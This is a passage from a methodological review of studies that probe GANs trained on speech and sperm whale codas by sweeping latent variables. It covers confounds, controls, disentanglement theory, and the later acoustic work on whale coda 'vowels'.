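The researchers report that the effect begins at around 5, so a sweep that stopped at 4.5, as in the [s] experiment, would have missed it. As bit 0 rises from −1 to 1, the mean frequency actually falls by about 640 Hz, and for the other bits it falls by 510 to 650 Hz (own calculation from the same slopes). As with the number of clicks, the bits behave alike near the training values and differ only further out. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that extreme values amplify something the generator already does in its training range. The researchers support this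 assumption with earlier results on speech, not with a measurement on the whale network.

Raising bit 3 from 1 to 12.5 increases the variation between clicks by about 240 Hz, while raising any of the other four bits reduces it. This result is less certain than the one for bit 0 because some of the comparison bits may still have been changing when the sweep ended. The researchers suspect that the curves for bits 1, 2 and 4 had not yet levelled off at 12.5, and SHAP still showed a consistent effect for bit 4 at high values.

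The researchers also compared whole spectra. They averaged the spectra of all 2,500 calls at each setting and calculated the Wasserstein distance from the average spectrum at a setting of 1. The average slope of this distance was 56.7 for bit 1 and 51.9 for bit 3, but only 22.0 to 27.7 for bits 0, 2 and 4. Bits 1 and 3 thus changed the overall spectrum most, and bit 0 least.

The low value for bit 0 is surprising because the Wasserstein distance between two spectra is never smaller than the difference between their mean frequencies, and bit 0 raises the mean by more than 1,000 Hz. The preprint attributes the low value to the late start of the effect, but a late start would not lower an average slope, which depends only on the values at the first and last settings. The value may be low because an average spectrum gives loud calls more weight than quiet ones, while the measurement of mean frequency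 counts every call equally. If so, bit 0 would mainly be raising the frequency of the quieter calls, which the researchers could test by measuring loud and quiet calls separately.

### Repeating the measurements

The experiment has three kinds of replication, and each covers a different source of error.

The simplest check used new noise values. The researchers had generated the calls for the acoustic measurements separately, with a different 2,500 sets of noise values. When they counted the clicks in those calls too, the ATE curves were almost identical to the first ones. Samples of 2,500 should agree this closely, because even if the number of clicks had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of each mean would be only 0.04 (own calculation), compared with a change of 1.3 clicks. Chance in the choice of noise values is therefore not a serious concern for the main result, though it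 may matter more for the rare calls with ten or eleven clicks.

The second replication used an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. This checkpoint came from epoch 12,500, while the main results come from epoch 14,600 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The same bit already controlled the number of clicks at the earlier epoch, so the effect was not a passing state of the network near the end of training. However, both copies come from the same run and share their starting weights and most of their training history.

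Only the third replication involved an independent network. The researchers trained a second fiwGAN, this one with six bits and a different random start. Again, one bit stood out in its effect on the number of clicks, this time bit 0, with a weaker effect from bit 4. A bit's number has no meaning, because nothing in training favours any particular position in the code. The size of the effect also seems to vary between networks, as the plotted scale reaches 4 clicks for the six-bit network, compared with 1 for the five-bit one. Beguš, Leban and Gero treat the existence of a consistent effect as more important than its size.

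The researchers also acknowledge a theoretical limit. Without labels, different training runs can produce equally realistic calls while distributing the properties differently among the bits. One run may swap two bits, and another may spread a property over several. If a property is spread out, changing one bit at a time would produce several moderate effects instead of one strong one, and the experimenter could overlook the property. The researchers therefore claim that a property such as the number of clicks is reliably concentrated along one or a few directions, not that a particular bit has a special meaning.

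Two networks support this claim for the number of clicks. The findings on spacing, regularity and the two acoustic properties rest on a single trained network, because the comparison with the six-bit network does not cover them. Training ten more networks would take about a month on one graphics card, at three days each, and would show how often a bit for mean frequency appears when the network starts from different weights.

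## Telling effects of the generator from properties of the data

Setting a latent variable to an extreme value nearly always changes the output. The change may reflect something in the training recordings, but it may also come from the network's arithmetic, the measuring program or the choice of baseline. Averaging over 2,500 sets of noise values makes the estimate of an effect more precise but doesn't separate these causes. Eight problems of this kind affect the experiments on speech and whale calls, and they need different tests.

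### Effects that disappear inside the training range

Beguš distrusted latent variables 41 and 98 of the speech network because the [s] disappeared from the output at values inside the training range. He found only a few such variables.

He is also wary of variables that barely raise the rate of [s] even at ±4.5, since any link they have with [s] inside the training range is probably incidental. A convincing variable therefore affects the rate of [s] both inside and outside that range.

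The test inside the range needs more outputs because the effect there is smaller. For one of the seven leading variables, the published slopes imply that about 3% of outputs contain an [s] at one training limit and 12% at the other. With around 150 outputs at each limit, an experimenter would detect that difference about four times in five (own calculation). With 30 or 40, they could easily miss it and dismiss a variable that does control [s].

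### Changes that several variables share

In the whale generator, raising bit 0, 2 or 4 from 1 to 12.5 lowers the average number of clicks by almost one. Three bits are unlikely to encode the same property equally strongly, so this drop probably comes from the generator or the click detector. For example, an extreme value may make one part of a call much louder than the rest. The detector ignores relatively low peaks, so it would miss some quieter clicks.

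The preprint of *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* treats a bit's movement in unison with the others as a sign that it does not encode the outcome. By that reasoning, each bit's change should be compared with the loss that most bits share, not with zero. Bit 1 gains 0.9 clicks while bits 0, 2 and 4 lose about 1.0, a difference of 1.9. Bit 3 loses only 0.4, so it differs from the shared loss by about 0.5, although its own change looks the smallest of the five. These differences measure what the bits encode only if the shared loss affects every bit equally, which no one has shown.

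Some bit must have the highest slope in any network, even one that encodes nothing. Dixon's Q test can roughly check whether bit 1 stands further apart from the others than bits usually do. It divides the gap between the suspected outlier and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. With five values, the ratio must exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Bit that stands out | Ratio | Significant at 5%? |
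|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 1 | 0.70 | Just short |
| Mean frequency | 0 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Variation in frequency between clicks | 3 | 0.61 | No |

(Own calculations from the preprint's average slopes above 1. The test assumes that the slopes of ordinary bits follow a normal distribution.)

For the number of clicks, the slopes over the whole sweep give 0.73, just past the threshold, so the result is borderline either way. A single bit also stood out in the second whale network, which is therefore important support. The finding on variation between clicks has no such support and is the weakest of the three.

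Five bits are too few to show how much variables normally differ, but the generator also has 95 noise variables. Sweeping 20 of them the same way, with all bits at zero, would give 20 more slopes for comparison. Noise variables tend to have smaller weights than codes, so they may need larger values to affect the output as much.

### Agreement between noise draws

Outputs at an extreme value resemble one another even in an untrained network, so the better evidence from the eight-word fiwGAN was that its codes produced different, recognisable words.

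Whale calls are harder to judge because no one knows which properties should be recognisable. Sweeping a latent variable in an untrained generator gives some idea of what the architecture does by itself, but the generator's later layers are untrained too, so it may produce no clicks to count.

For a closer comparison, the experimenter can shuffle only the pushed variable's first-layer weights in the trained network and repeat the sweep. This needs no further training, and it keeps the sizes of the weights but removes the pattern that training gave them. If ten different shuffles change the number of clicks about as much as the original weights do, the original effect is no evidence of an encoding.

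### A click detector on noisy calls

Generated whale calls become noisier as the value of a latent bit increases. The click detector is biased toward evenly spaced peaks, so it could make noisy calls seem more regular than they are.

Suppose a call has four clicks, at 0, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70 seconds. The intervals are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 47 milliseconds. Noise then adds two tall peaks, at 0.23 and 0.47 seconds. Each is 30 milliseconds from a real click, and the detector requires at least 40 milliseconds between clicks, so it can keep only one peak of each pair. The most evenly spaced choice is 0, 0.23, 0.47 and 0.70 seconds. The detector still counts four clicks, but the standard deviation falls to 5 milliseconds (own example).

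A bit that only adds noise could raise the measured regularity, because more noise gives more peaks to choose from. The measured rhythm does become more regular as bit 1 rises, which is what this error would produce.

One reply is that the same detector gives different results for different bits. In five-click calls, raising bit 0 makes the rhythm less regular, so the detector doesn't turn every increase into greater regularity. This is a good reply if the bits add similar amounts of noise. If bit 1 adds more than bit 0, the detector could still cause some of the difference between them. Measuring the sound level between clicks at each setting would show whether bit 1 adds more noise.

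Beguš, Leban and Gero also report, with tests in their supplement, that their conclusions don't depend on specific detector parameters. For regularity, the most useful check is to replace the detector's preference for even spacing with another rule, such as choosing the tallest peaks. Another is to add noise to real codas whose click times are known. If the detected rhythm becomes more regular as the noise increases, the known click times can be used to measure the error.

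The whale recordings aren't public, but the trained models and intermediate data are. Other researchers can therefore run a different detector on the same generated calls.

### A baseline outside the bits' own values

Beguš designed the fiwGAN with bits that are always 0 or 1 in training, but the whale study measures many effects from a baseline of −1.

The preprint's example of a call with the first bit at −1 and the others at zero is mostly noise. An effect measured from −1 therefore includes the change from noise to something like a coda.

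Zero would be a better baseline because all five sweeps have the same code there, with every bit at zero. With the same noise values, the generator also produces the same calls at that point in all five sweeps, so the curves start from the same mean.

The published sweep skips both 0 and 1, the two values each bit had in training. Generating 2,500 calls with every bit at 0, and 2,500 more with each bit in turn at 1, would show the effect of changing each bit from 0 to 1. This would take 15,000 calls, compared with more than 250,000 in the study. Running all 32 codes would take 80,000 calls and would also show whether the effect of one bit depends on the others.

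### Output of fixed length

Generated whale calls last only about two seconds, so a variable that only adds clicks would also seem to control their spacing. Beguš, Leban and Gero avoid much of this problem by separately analysing calls with different numbers of clicks.

Even when the calls are separated this way, the standard deviation of the intervals still depends on tempo. Halving every interval halves the standard deviation without changing the rhythm. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean interval corrects for this. For five-click calls, the preprint reports slopes for bit 1 of −0.006 for the standard deviation and −0.009 for the mean. If both slopes have the same unit, increasing bit 1 lowers the ratio, making the rhythm more regular relative to its tempo, as long as the ratio starts below two thirds. The ratio is one third for intervals of 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 seconds, which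 is roughly the pattern of a 1+1+3 coda. So bit 1 probably affects regularity as well as tempo, barring detector errors (own calculation).

A bit might also encode when the call starts within the two seconds, since the random silence before each training coda made the starting time vary. If a call starts late, its last clicks may not fit, so a bit that made calls start earlier could increase the number of clicks without encoding that number. Plotting the number of clicks against the time of the first click would test this.

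### Properties that depend on several variables

The procedure is simplest when each property has one latent variable. In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, Jingyi Chen and Micha Elsner (2023) tested whether this holds for nasal sounds, in which air flows through the nose.

French speakers distinguish words by nasal vowels, which can occur without a following nasal consonant, as in *ponte*. English vowels become nasal only before a nasal consonant, as in *ban*, so linguists usually describe English with a single nasal feature, on the consonant. If a generator encodes speech the way linguists describe it, a network trained on French should have separate variables for nasal vowels and nasal consonants, while one trained on English should need a variable only for the consonants.

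Chen and Elsner trained a separate ciwGAN on each language, using short clips of a vowel and the consonant after it. They then trained two more on artificially balanced data.

| Clip | English | French | Balanced English | Balanced French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel and stop, as in *bad* | 5,570 | 2,577 | 5,570 | 1,031 |
| Vowel and nasal consonant, as in *ban* | 3,159 | 1,031 | 5,570 | 1,031 |
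| French nasal vowel and stop, as in *ponte* | 0 | 1,031 | 0 | 1,031 |
| French nasal vowel and nasal consonant, as in *mon ami* | 0 | 47 | 0 | 1,031 |

Chen and Elsner used a neural network trained on real speech to label the generator's outputs, 3,840 of them for English. They then used regression to select the latent variables most strongly linked to nasality. For 100 sets of latent values, they varied these variables, first one at a time and then in pairs, from −5 to 5 in steps of 1.

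In the English network, regression selected seven variables for nasal consonants, but only variables 13 and 90 had a strong effect in the sweep. When Chen and Elsner moved the two together, only variable 90 had a clear effect. None of the seven variables selected for nasal vowels changed the vowels in a regular way, and the two strongest, 4 and 37, mainly affected the consonant. Every combination that produced nasal vowels also produced nasal consonants, as in English.

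The French network had separate variables for nasal consonants and nasal vowels. Variable 4 had the most influence on the consonants, and variable 37 had some. The vowels tended to appear when variable 88 was positive and variable 91 was negative, so neither variable controlled them alone.

Balancing the data changed these results. In the balanced English network, nasal consonants appeared unless variables 60 and 68 were both negative, and nasal vowels appeared when neither variable 60 nor variable 71 was negative. The network also produced a few nasal vowels before a stop, a sequence its training data did not contain. In the balanced French network, Chen and Elsner no longer found any variables that controlled only nasal vowels.

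Chen and Elsner conclude that the link between latent variables and properties is often many-to-one, and that it depends on how often each type of syllable occurs in the data. The [s] network had already given one reason to expect many-to-one links, since at least seven of its variables corresponded to a single sound. Chen and Elsner add that two variables can depend on each other, so that one cannot describe the effect of either without the other.

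Their explanation for the differences between networks is less certain. They appear to have trained one network on each data set, and two networks trained on the same data can also differ. In the original French data, most of the nasal vowels were the same vowel, so variables 88 and 91 might partly have controlled which vowel the network produced. The balanced French set used only *o*-like vowels, which removed that possibility but also changed the frequencies. It also needed 1,031 clips of a type that appeared only 47 times in the original set, so it probably repeated recordings.

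The labels may also introduce error. TIMIT doesn't mark nasal vowels, so for English Chen and Elsner combined a vowel detector with a detector trained on nasal consonants. The combined detector may respond most readily where a vowel runs into a nasal consonant, which would make nasal vowels and nasal consonants seem to occur together. They also examined noise variables, which a Q-network doesn't have to recover, so the result is weaker evidence about codes.

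Dependence between variables can mislead an experimenter who sweeps one variable in two ways. If nasal vowels require variable 88 to be positive and variable 91 to be negative, raising variable 88 while variable 91 stays random can produce them only about half the time. The experimenter might conclude that variable 88 has a weak effect, when it has a strong effect under one condition. At a large enough value, variable 88 may instead outweigh variable 91, and the experimenter will miss the condition even though it holds inside the training range.

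A rate that levels off well below 100% is a warning sign. The experimenter can run a regression on the outputs already labelled at that setting to see which other latent variables separate those with the property from those without it. If one stands out, the next step is to sweep it together with the original variable.

The whale study has a related weakness, acknowledged in its preprint. Training does not guarantee that a bit has the same effect for every set of noise values. The average effect over the 2,500 sets is still correct, but it may describe few of the individual calls. A bit that adds three clicks to half of the calls and removes one from the rest has the same average effect as a bit that adds one click to every call. Since the study generated every call at every setting, a histogram of the individual changes would distinguish these cases.

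### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Even perfect training would not guarantee a separate latent variable for each property. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled variables from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem applies to two or more latent variables with independent, continuous distributions, such as noise variables.

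The proof compares two generators. Suppose that in a generator *G*, variable *z*₁ controls only the loudness of a sound and *z*₂ only its pitch. Let *f* be a reversible function that mixes *z*₁ and *z*₂ but leaves their joint distribution exactly as it was. A second generator can first undo the mixing and then apply the first:

$$G'(z) = G(f^{-1}(z))$$

Applying *f*⁻¹ to random latent values doesn't change their distribution, so *G* and *G*′ produce every sound with the same probability. But in *G*′, changing one latent variable alters both loudness and pitch. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's thesis, points out that variables disentangled with respect to one generator must be entangled with respect to the other. A training method receives only the sounds, so it cannot determine which generator produced them.

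For normally distributed variables, *f* can be a rotation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, notes that the result also holds for variables drawn evenly from an interval. One can convert each value to the normal value of the same rank, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. The pair (0.5, 0) then becomes about (0.37, 0.37), so changing one original variable changes both new ones (own example).

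The theorem doesn't cover the bits of a fiwGAN, because they have no continuous distribution, but counting leads to a similar conclusion. Five bits give 32 codes. If all codes are equally likely, one can reassign the 32 kinds of output among them in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways without changing the overall mix of sounds or how much information the sounds carry about the code. Only 3,840 of these assignments reorder the bits or swap 0 and 1 without doing anything else. In all the others, at least one bit changes meaning (own calculation).

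For example, a generator could produce many clicks when two bits are equal and few when they differ. Turning on the first bit would then remove clicks if the second bit is 0 and add them if it is 1. The whale sweeps kept the other bits at zero, so they would have shown only the decrease in clicks.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* notes that the theorem does not make disentanglement impossible in practice. Real networks and data are not arbitrary. A generator's first layer adds up its latent variables, which probably makes simple links between bits and properties easier to learn than most alternatives. But Locatello and colleagues also found in their experiments that well-disentangled models apparently could not be identified without labels. A listener can supply labels for English words, but no one can do so for whale calls.

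Extreme values add a further uncertainty, because two generators that match over the training range, as *G* and *G*′ do, can still differ in any way outside it. No number of whale recordings therefore determines what a generator produces when a latent variable is set to 12.5.

Beguš, Leban and Gero cite this theorem when they decline to claim a unique meaning for any particular bit. In their six-bit network, bit 0 and, more weakly, bit 4 both affect the number of clicks, which could be a mild case of a property spread over two bits.

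### Four controls

The tests above each address one problem. Four broader controls address several at once.

Running the same sweep on an untrained generator shows what the architecture and the measuring program produce without any data. This takes little computing, so an experimenter can repeat it with a hundred sets of random weights and record how far the most extreme bit usually stands apart from the others. Differences between bits are more useful than the size of each effect, since training changes the size of the weights. Donahue and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which untrained WaveGANs produced peaks at regular frequencies, but they did not sweep a latent variable.

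One test is to repeat the sweep on a generator trained on data without the property. For [s], this means removing the 533 clips that begin with it, training again and searching for a variable that produces a hiss. For mean frequency, the experimenter could filter the codas so that all have the same mean. The test is even simpler for the number of clicks, because four of the five coda types in the whale data have five clicks and the other has four. Leaving out the four-click type would remove the variation among the selected codas. If one bit still affected the number of clicks more than the others did, differences between those types could not be the reason. The recordings would still contain fainter clicks from other whales, though, and these might need to be filtered out too.

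Chen and Elsner's balanced data sets come close to this control, but they change how often a property occurs instead of removing it. Šegedin's comparison of generators trained with and without a restriction on [s] also comes close, though he fed random numbers into the convolutional layers and did not set latent variables outside their training range.

Retraining with new random seeds shows whether a property depends on the starting weights. The retraining in the whale study also changed the size of the code. Both networks had a bit that stood out, and this agreement is more convincing because two things had changed. If the networks had disagreed, it would have been unclear whether the seed or the code size was responsible, so further retraining should keep the code the same size.

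The effects of latent variables set outside the training range agree with their effects inside it for the [s] network's seven leading variables, taken together, and for the ciwGAN trained on reduplicated words. For the whale generator, the published averages are not enough to determine whether the effects agree.

Beguš, Leban and Gero's article does not report a sweep of an untrained generator or of one trained on altered recordings. The sweep of the untrained generator should come first, because it would take hours instead of days. Training a generator on the recordings without the four-click codas would test the study's main result most directly, and would take about three days on one graphics card if it takes as long as training the original network.

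### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The property appears at ±4.5 but not between −1 and 1 | A by-product of something else the variable encodes | Compare outputs at the two training limits, with enough of them to detect a small effect |
| Several variables change the outcome by the same amount | A general effect of large inputs, or of the measuring program | Measure each variable against the shared change, and sweep noise variables for comparison |
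| Outputs with different noise values are nearly identical | The pushed variable outweighs the rest, as it would in an untrained network | Shuffle the variable's first-layer weights and repeat the sweep |
| Clicks seem more regular as the output gets noisier | The detector prefers evenly spaced peaks | Use another selection rule, and add noise to real codas with known click times |
| Every bit adds clicks between −1 and 1 | The baseline of −1 lies outside the bits' training values and often gives noise | Use 0 as the baseline and measure the change from 0 to 1 |
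| Calls with more clicks have shorter intervals | All clicks must fit into about two seconds | Compare calls with equal numbers of clicks, divide the spread by the mean interval, and check starting times |
| The rate of a property levels off well below 100% | The effect depends on another latent variable | Use regression on the outputs at that setting, then sweep both variables together |
| A property moves to another bit, or spreads over several, after retraining | The data do not determine how properties divide among the variables | Train several networks and look for the same property in any bit or pair of bits |

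## Checking a finding against real recordings

The sweeps of the whale generator pointed to two acoustic properties, the mean frequency of the clicks and how much the frequency varies within a coda. A generator can produce sounds that whales don't make, so only real recordings can confirm that whales vary either property.

The sweeps also don't identify the property precisely. Mean frequency can rise because a peak in the spectrum moves up, because a low peak disappears, or because noise fills the higher frequencies. Only recordings can show which of these happens in real codas.

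### One spectral peak or two

*Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,181 clicks from 1,375 codas. All the codas came from whales off Dominica wearing recording tags, so the distance between whale and hydrophone hardly changed.

In an ordinary spectrogram of a coda, long silences separate very short clicks. Beguš and colleagues therefore cut out 15 milliseconds around each click and joined the pieces. One of them then sorted the codas by the number of spectral peaks into a-codas and i-codas. The a-codas have one peak below 10 kHz, at 5,780 Hz on average, and the i-codas have two, at 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. The names come from human vowels, which are distinguished by similar peaks, called formants.

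A program repeated the sorting with linear predictive coding, which models a sound as a source passing through a few resonances and is a standard method for measuring vowels. The table shows the four whales with the most codas. Its last column gives the agreement a program would reach by labelling every coda an a-coda (own calculation).

| Whale | a-codas | i-codas | Peak of a-codas, Hz | Peaks of i-codas, Hz | Program agrees with hand label | Agreement if all were a-codas |
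|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atwood | 208 | 151 | 6,266 | 3,586 and 6,563 | 90.3% | 58% |
| Fork | 182 | 111 | 5,738 | 3,830 and 6,414 | 80.9% | 62% |
| Pinchy | 78 | 62 | 6,015 | 3,649 and 6,497 | 89.3% | 56% |
| TBB | 88 | 29 | 5,464 | 4,386 and 7,290 | 79.5% | 75% |

The program does much better than this baseline for three of the whales but only slightly better for TBB. Beguš and colleagues also tried many settings and kept those that best matched the hand labels for each whale, so the program's agreement with those labels is not fully independent.

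They found both types in all ten whales they analysed, but they had left out three others that had few codas and no i-codas. One of the three, Soursop, had 34 codas. If Soursop made i-codas at the lowest rate among the ten whales, about 10%, the chance of finding none in 34 codas would be only about 3% (own calculation, which treats codas as independent). Some whales may therefore rarely or never make i-codas, though noisy recordings could also hide the second peak that marks an i-coda.

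The main evidence for two separate types is that the clicks within a coda usually match. A program that counted the peaks in each click separately found no mismatched click in 78% of codas, one in 12%, and two or more in 9%. If the number of peaks in each click were independent of the others, all the clicks would match in only about 12% of five-click codas (own calculation). Beguš and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that whales control the type. But a coda lasts less than two seconds, so any slowly changing influence on the clicks, such as depth or posture, would also make them match.

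In some codas the peaks also moved from click to click. Beguš and colleagues call these diphthongs, after vowels that change as a speaker says them, and describe rising, falling, rising-falling and falling-rising patterns. In another pattern, the first click has a much higher peak than the rest.

To count such codas, they measured how far each click's peak frequency was from the first click's and from the previous click's. For almost 70% of a-codas, the average distance was at or near zero, and a statistical model with two clusters fitted the distances better than models with one, three, four or five. This is weak evidence that diphthongs form a separate category. The 3.5-millisecond segments used here resolve frequencies only to about 290 Hz, so many small movements may register as zero. Two clusters would then fit the many zeros and the spread of larger values better, even if the real movements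 formed a continuum.

### Depth, movement and recording angle

A tag also records the whale's depth and orientation. Beguš and colleagues found almost no correlation between the frequency of the spectral peak and the whale's heading (0.002) or roll (0.01). Peak frequency correlated weakly with pitch, the upward or downward tilt of the body (−0.26), and more strongly with depth (0.59). Depth thus accounts for about a third of the variation in peak frequency (own calculation).

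They expected some effect of depth, because air sacs in the whale's head shrink under pressure. They suggest that one of these, the distal air sac, acts as a resonator, as the human mouth and throat do. A tube closed at both ends resonates at

$$f = \frac{c}{2L}$$

where *c* is the speed of sound in air and *L* the length of the tube. Shortening the tube from 2.7 to 2.2 centimetres raises the frequency from about 6,400 to 7,800 Hz, a change the size of one they observed between two clicks of a single coda. A whale might make that change with its muscles, but pressure might make it too.

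They respond to the depth problem by pointing out that the patterns occur at many depths. The whale TBB made a coda with falling peaks and then one with rising peaks during the same dive, which depth alone can't explain. But these are selected examples, and they mostly concern diphthongs. A more informative test for the two main types would measure how well depth predicts whether a coda has one peak or two.

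The order of the codas gives some evidence about the cause. In the first of two exchanges that Beguš and colleagues transcribed, Pinchy made 22 codas and changed type four times. Shuffling the same codas at random would give nine or ten changes on average (own calculation). Pinchy thus tended to repeat a type, which one would expect either from a slowly changing cause or from a whale repeating itself on purpose. Pinchy and another whale sometimes made different types at the same time during this exchange, so a disturbance affecting the whole recording can't explain the pattern.

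The best evidence on recording angle comes from a session in which TBB and a second whale, Sally, both wore tags. The two tags recorded 17 of the same codas from different positions, and the spectra matched almost completely. This is the right test, but it covers only one pair of whales on one occasion.

### Echoes, arousal and control

Several marine biologists doubted the result when it appeared. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". He pointed out that a sperm whale click consists of several pulses, which can add ripples to the spectrum of a recording. He thinks the researchers did too little to rule out this effect.

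The spacing of the ripples can be checked against the published numbers. Two copies of a sound separated by a delay τ reinforce each other at frequencies 1/τ apart. The first two pulses of a click are about 3.1 milliseconds apart, which gives ripples every 320 Hz. The two peaks of an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart, which requires a delay of only 0.35 milliseconds, or an extra path of half a metre in water (own calculation). The main pulses are therefore too far apart to produce the pattern. The program that counted peaks in single clicks also used a segment that ended before the second pulse, though it was long enough to include an earlier echo, for example from inside the whale's head.

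The forum post *how articulate are the whales* argues for such an echo. Its author reran the peak counts on the published data with many settings, expecting the two types to vanish. In more than half of the settings, at least 90% of the counts stayed the same. The author accepted that the types are real features of the recordings, but attributed the second peak to interference between sound that leaves the head directly and sound that first bounces off the air sac.

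The post mainly argues that no known muscle can reshape a filter within a five-millisecond click. Commenters replied that a whale wouldn't need to do this, because it could set its air sac before a coda and hold it there. Only the mixed codas would require changes between clicks, which the author concedes would be fast but not impossible. Another commenter noted that a whale might control the interference itself, so even if an echo inside the head causes the difference, the whale could still be producing it deliberately.

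The author also thinks that the single peak of a-codas and the upper peak of i-codas are the same peak, near 6 kHz, and that the echo adds the lower peak of i-codas. The averages don't quite fit this, because the upper peak of i-codas is higher than the peak of a-codas in nine of the ten whales, by roughly 300 to 2,400 Hz. An echo that cut a dip into one broad peak would fit better, since it would leave a peak on either side of the dip.

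An echo with a fixed delay should produce evenly spaced peaks, including one near 9,400 Hz if the click has enough energy there. Beguš and colleagues kept only the two highest peaks below 10 kHz, so their averages can't show whether a third exists. An echo's delay should also change with the listener's angle, so the match between the two tags is evidence against an echo.

Beguš told Science News that he had worried about artifacts from the beginning, and that his team had since found the pattern in recordings made by other laboratories with different equipment. That would be strong evidence, but the team had not published it at the time.

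Stephanie King, of the University of Bristol, suggested that the types may instead reflect arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed the whale is. Shane Gero, one of the researchers, agreed that they might encode an emotional state. Arousal would be a smaller problem for the sweep than an echo in the recordings, because the property would still vary in real codas, and other whales might even use it. But it would not work like a vowel that distinguishes words.

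Nobody has yet shown that whales respond to the difference between one-peak and two-peak codas. Rendell made this objection, and Beguš and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the patterns have no established function. Their transcripts contain 17 pairs of overlapping codas in which each coda's type is clear. The two whales used the same type in ten pairs, while chance would give about eight (own count). Seventeen pairs are too few to show whether whales match each other's types. A more direct test would be to play whales the same rhythm with one peak or two and compare their replies.

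### Links between type, rhythm and length

A second study looked for regularities in how whales use the two types. Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, report five:

- The mix of a-codas and i-codas depends on the rhythm.
- Generally, a-codas last longer than i-codas.
- The lengths of i-codas form two groups, short and long.
- Whales differ in the typical length of their codas.
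- When the first or last click of a coda has the wrong type, it often matches the neighbouring coda.

A poster on the same work, *The phonology of sperm whale Physeter macrocephalus coda vowels*, reports a sample of 3,948 codas from 15 whales of one clan.

The link between coda type and rhythm is evidence against a random recording error. According to National Geographic's *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*, codas with the 1+1+3 rhythm were evenly split between a-codas and i-codas, while a-codas were more common in other rhythms. An echo from the sea surface or a badly placed tag should not favour one rhythm. Arousal might explain the link if whales use different rhythms when calm and when excited. Individual habits could also contribute, because i-codas make up half of one whale's sample and a tenth of another's.

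Codas with different rhythms have different typical lengths, so a difference in length between a-codas and i-codas is more informative when both have the same rhythm and come from the same whale.

The result on mismatched clicks may explain some of the mixed codas. Beguš and colleagues compare the pattern to coarticulation in speech, where a sound takes on features of its neighbour because the mouth is already moving. Since there are only two types, a mismatched click that matches a neighbouring coda occurs where a whale is about to switch types or has just switched. A muscle that moves too early or too late would produce this, as would a slow drift in depth or posture that crosses the boundary between one peak and two during a coda. Tag data from those moments could help distinguish these causes.

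All five results describe structure, which doesn't establish meaning. In Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, Beguš said his team does not know for certain whether the types carry meaning. Mason Youngblood of Stony Brook University, who took no part in the study, considered it undeniable that the sounds can convey more information than researchers had thought. His claim is about capacity, since two types on every rhythm make more distinct signals available, whether or not whales use them.

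### How independent the confirmation is

In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero write that the patterns in the recordings correspond one-to-one to the acoustic properties their generator encoded. They match the a-codas and i-codas to bit 0, which changes mean frequency, and the diphthongs to bit 3, which changes the variation between clicks. They regard this correspondence as experimental validation of the method.

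The sweep measured mean frequency and did not count peaks, so its match to real codas is loose. If both peaks of an i-coda are equally strong, its mean lies near 5,170 Hz, about 600 Hz below that of an a-coda (own calculation). Bit 0 could therefore switch between the two types, but it could also encode depth, which shifts the peaks of real clicks too. Bit 3 could encode diphthongs, or codas with uneven noise. Counting the peaks in the generator's output while sweeping bit 0 would help to decide between the two explanations for that bit. If it encodes coda type, many calls should change from two peaks to one as their mean frequency rises.

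The studies also overlap in their researchers and recordings. All three researchers who ran the sweep are among the five who reported the two types, and Beguš and Gero also worked on the later study. The generator's training codas came from the same tagging project as the codas in which the researchers found the types. Both studies of the recordings started from 3,948 codas, almost certainly the same set.

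This overlap is harmless if the question is only whether the generator learned something present in its training data. It makes artifacts harder to rule out, because a fault in the tag recordings would affect both the generator and the later measurements. It also limits the finding to one clan of whales.

It is harder to judge how much the sweep contributed to the finding. Earlier acoustic studies had reported sperm whale clicks with one or two peaks, but mainly treated them as an effect of depth, and some covered only echolocation clicks. Beguš and colleagues describe their search as a post hoc analysis of a clue from the generator. They found structure in the property the sweep suggested, but they might also have found structure in other properties. An analyst could test this more fairly by searching the recordings for several properties, some suggested by a sweep and some not, without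 knowing which were which.

Work by outside researchers offers limited support. Sinha and Chavan analysed 1,952 codas from 63 publicly shared recordings in *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026). They used neural networks trained on other audio to group clicks by sound, and separately to group whole codas. Knowing which click sounds a coda contained helped predict its group, even when its timing was already known. Their *Music of the Deep* (2026) puts the gain in accuracy at about 16 percentage points.

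Clicks therefore differ in more than timing. But a recording of a coda is mostly clicks, so we would expect their sound to help predict the sound of the whole. Neither paper tests the a and i types, and the files don't identify the hydrophone, the whale or its position. Sinha and Chavan warn that equipment and orientation can change a click's spectrum.

### Longer codas and regular rhythm

The sweep of bit 1 also suggested that, in codas with more clicks than any in the training data, the intervals become shorter and more regular as the number of clicks increases. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* reports the same trend in real codas, citing a 2016 study of Atlantic sperm whales by Gero and colleagues.

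The generator could not have learned this by extending a simple trend in its training codas. The only four-click type was regular, while the five-click types included the uneven 1+1+3, so if anything, codas with more clicks were less regular. This makes the agreement more interesting, but part of it has ordinary explanations, including the two-second limit on the output and the click detector's bias toward even spacing. Some of the faint background clicks in the training clips may also have belonged to longer codas.

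The comparison concerns only the direction of the trend, and Gero, who worked on both studies, knew that direction in advance. Also, not all real long codas are regular. The 2025 study includes examples of seven, nine and ten clicks whose intervals increase from start to finish.

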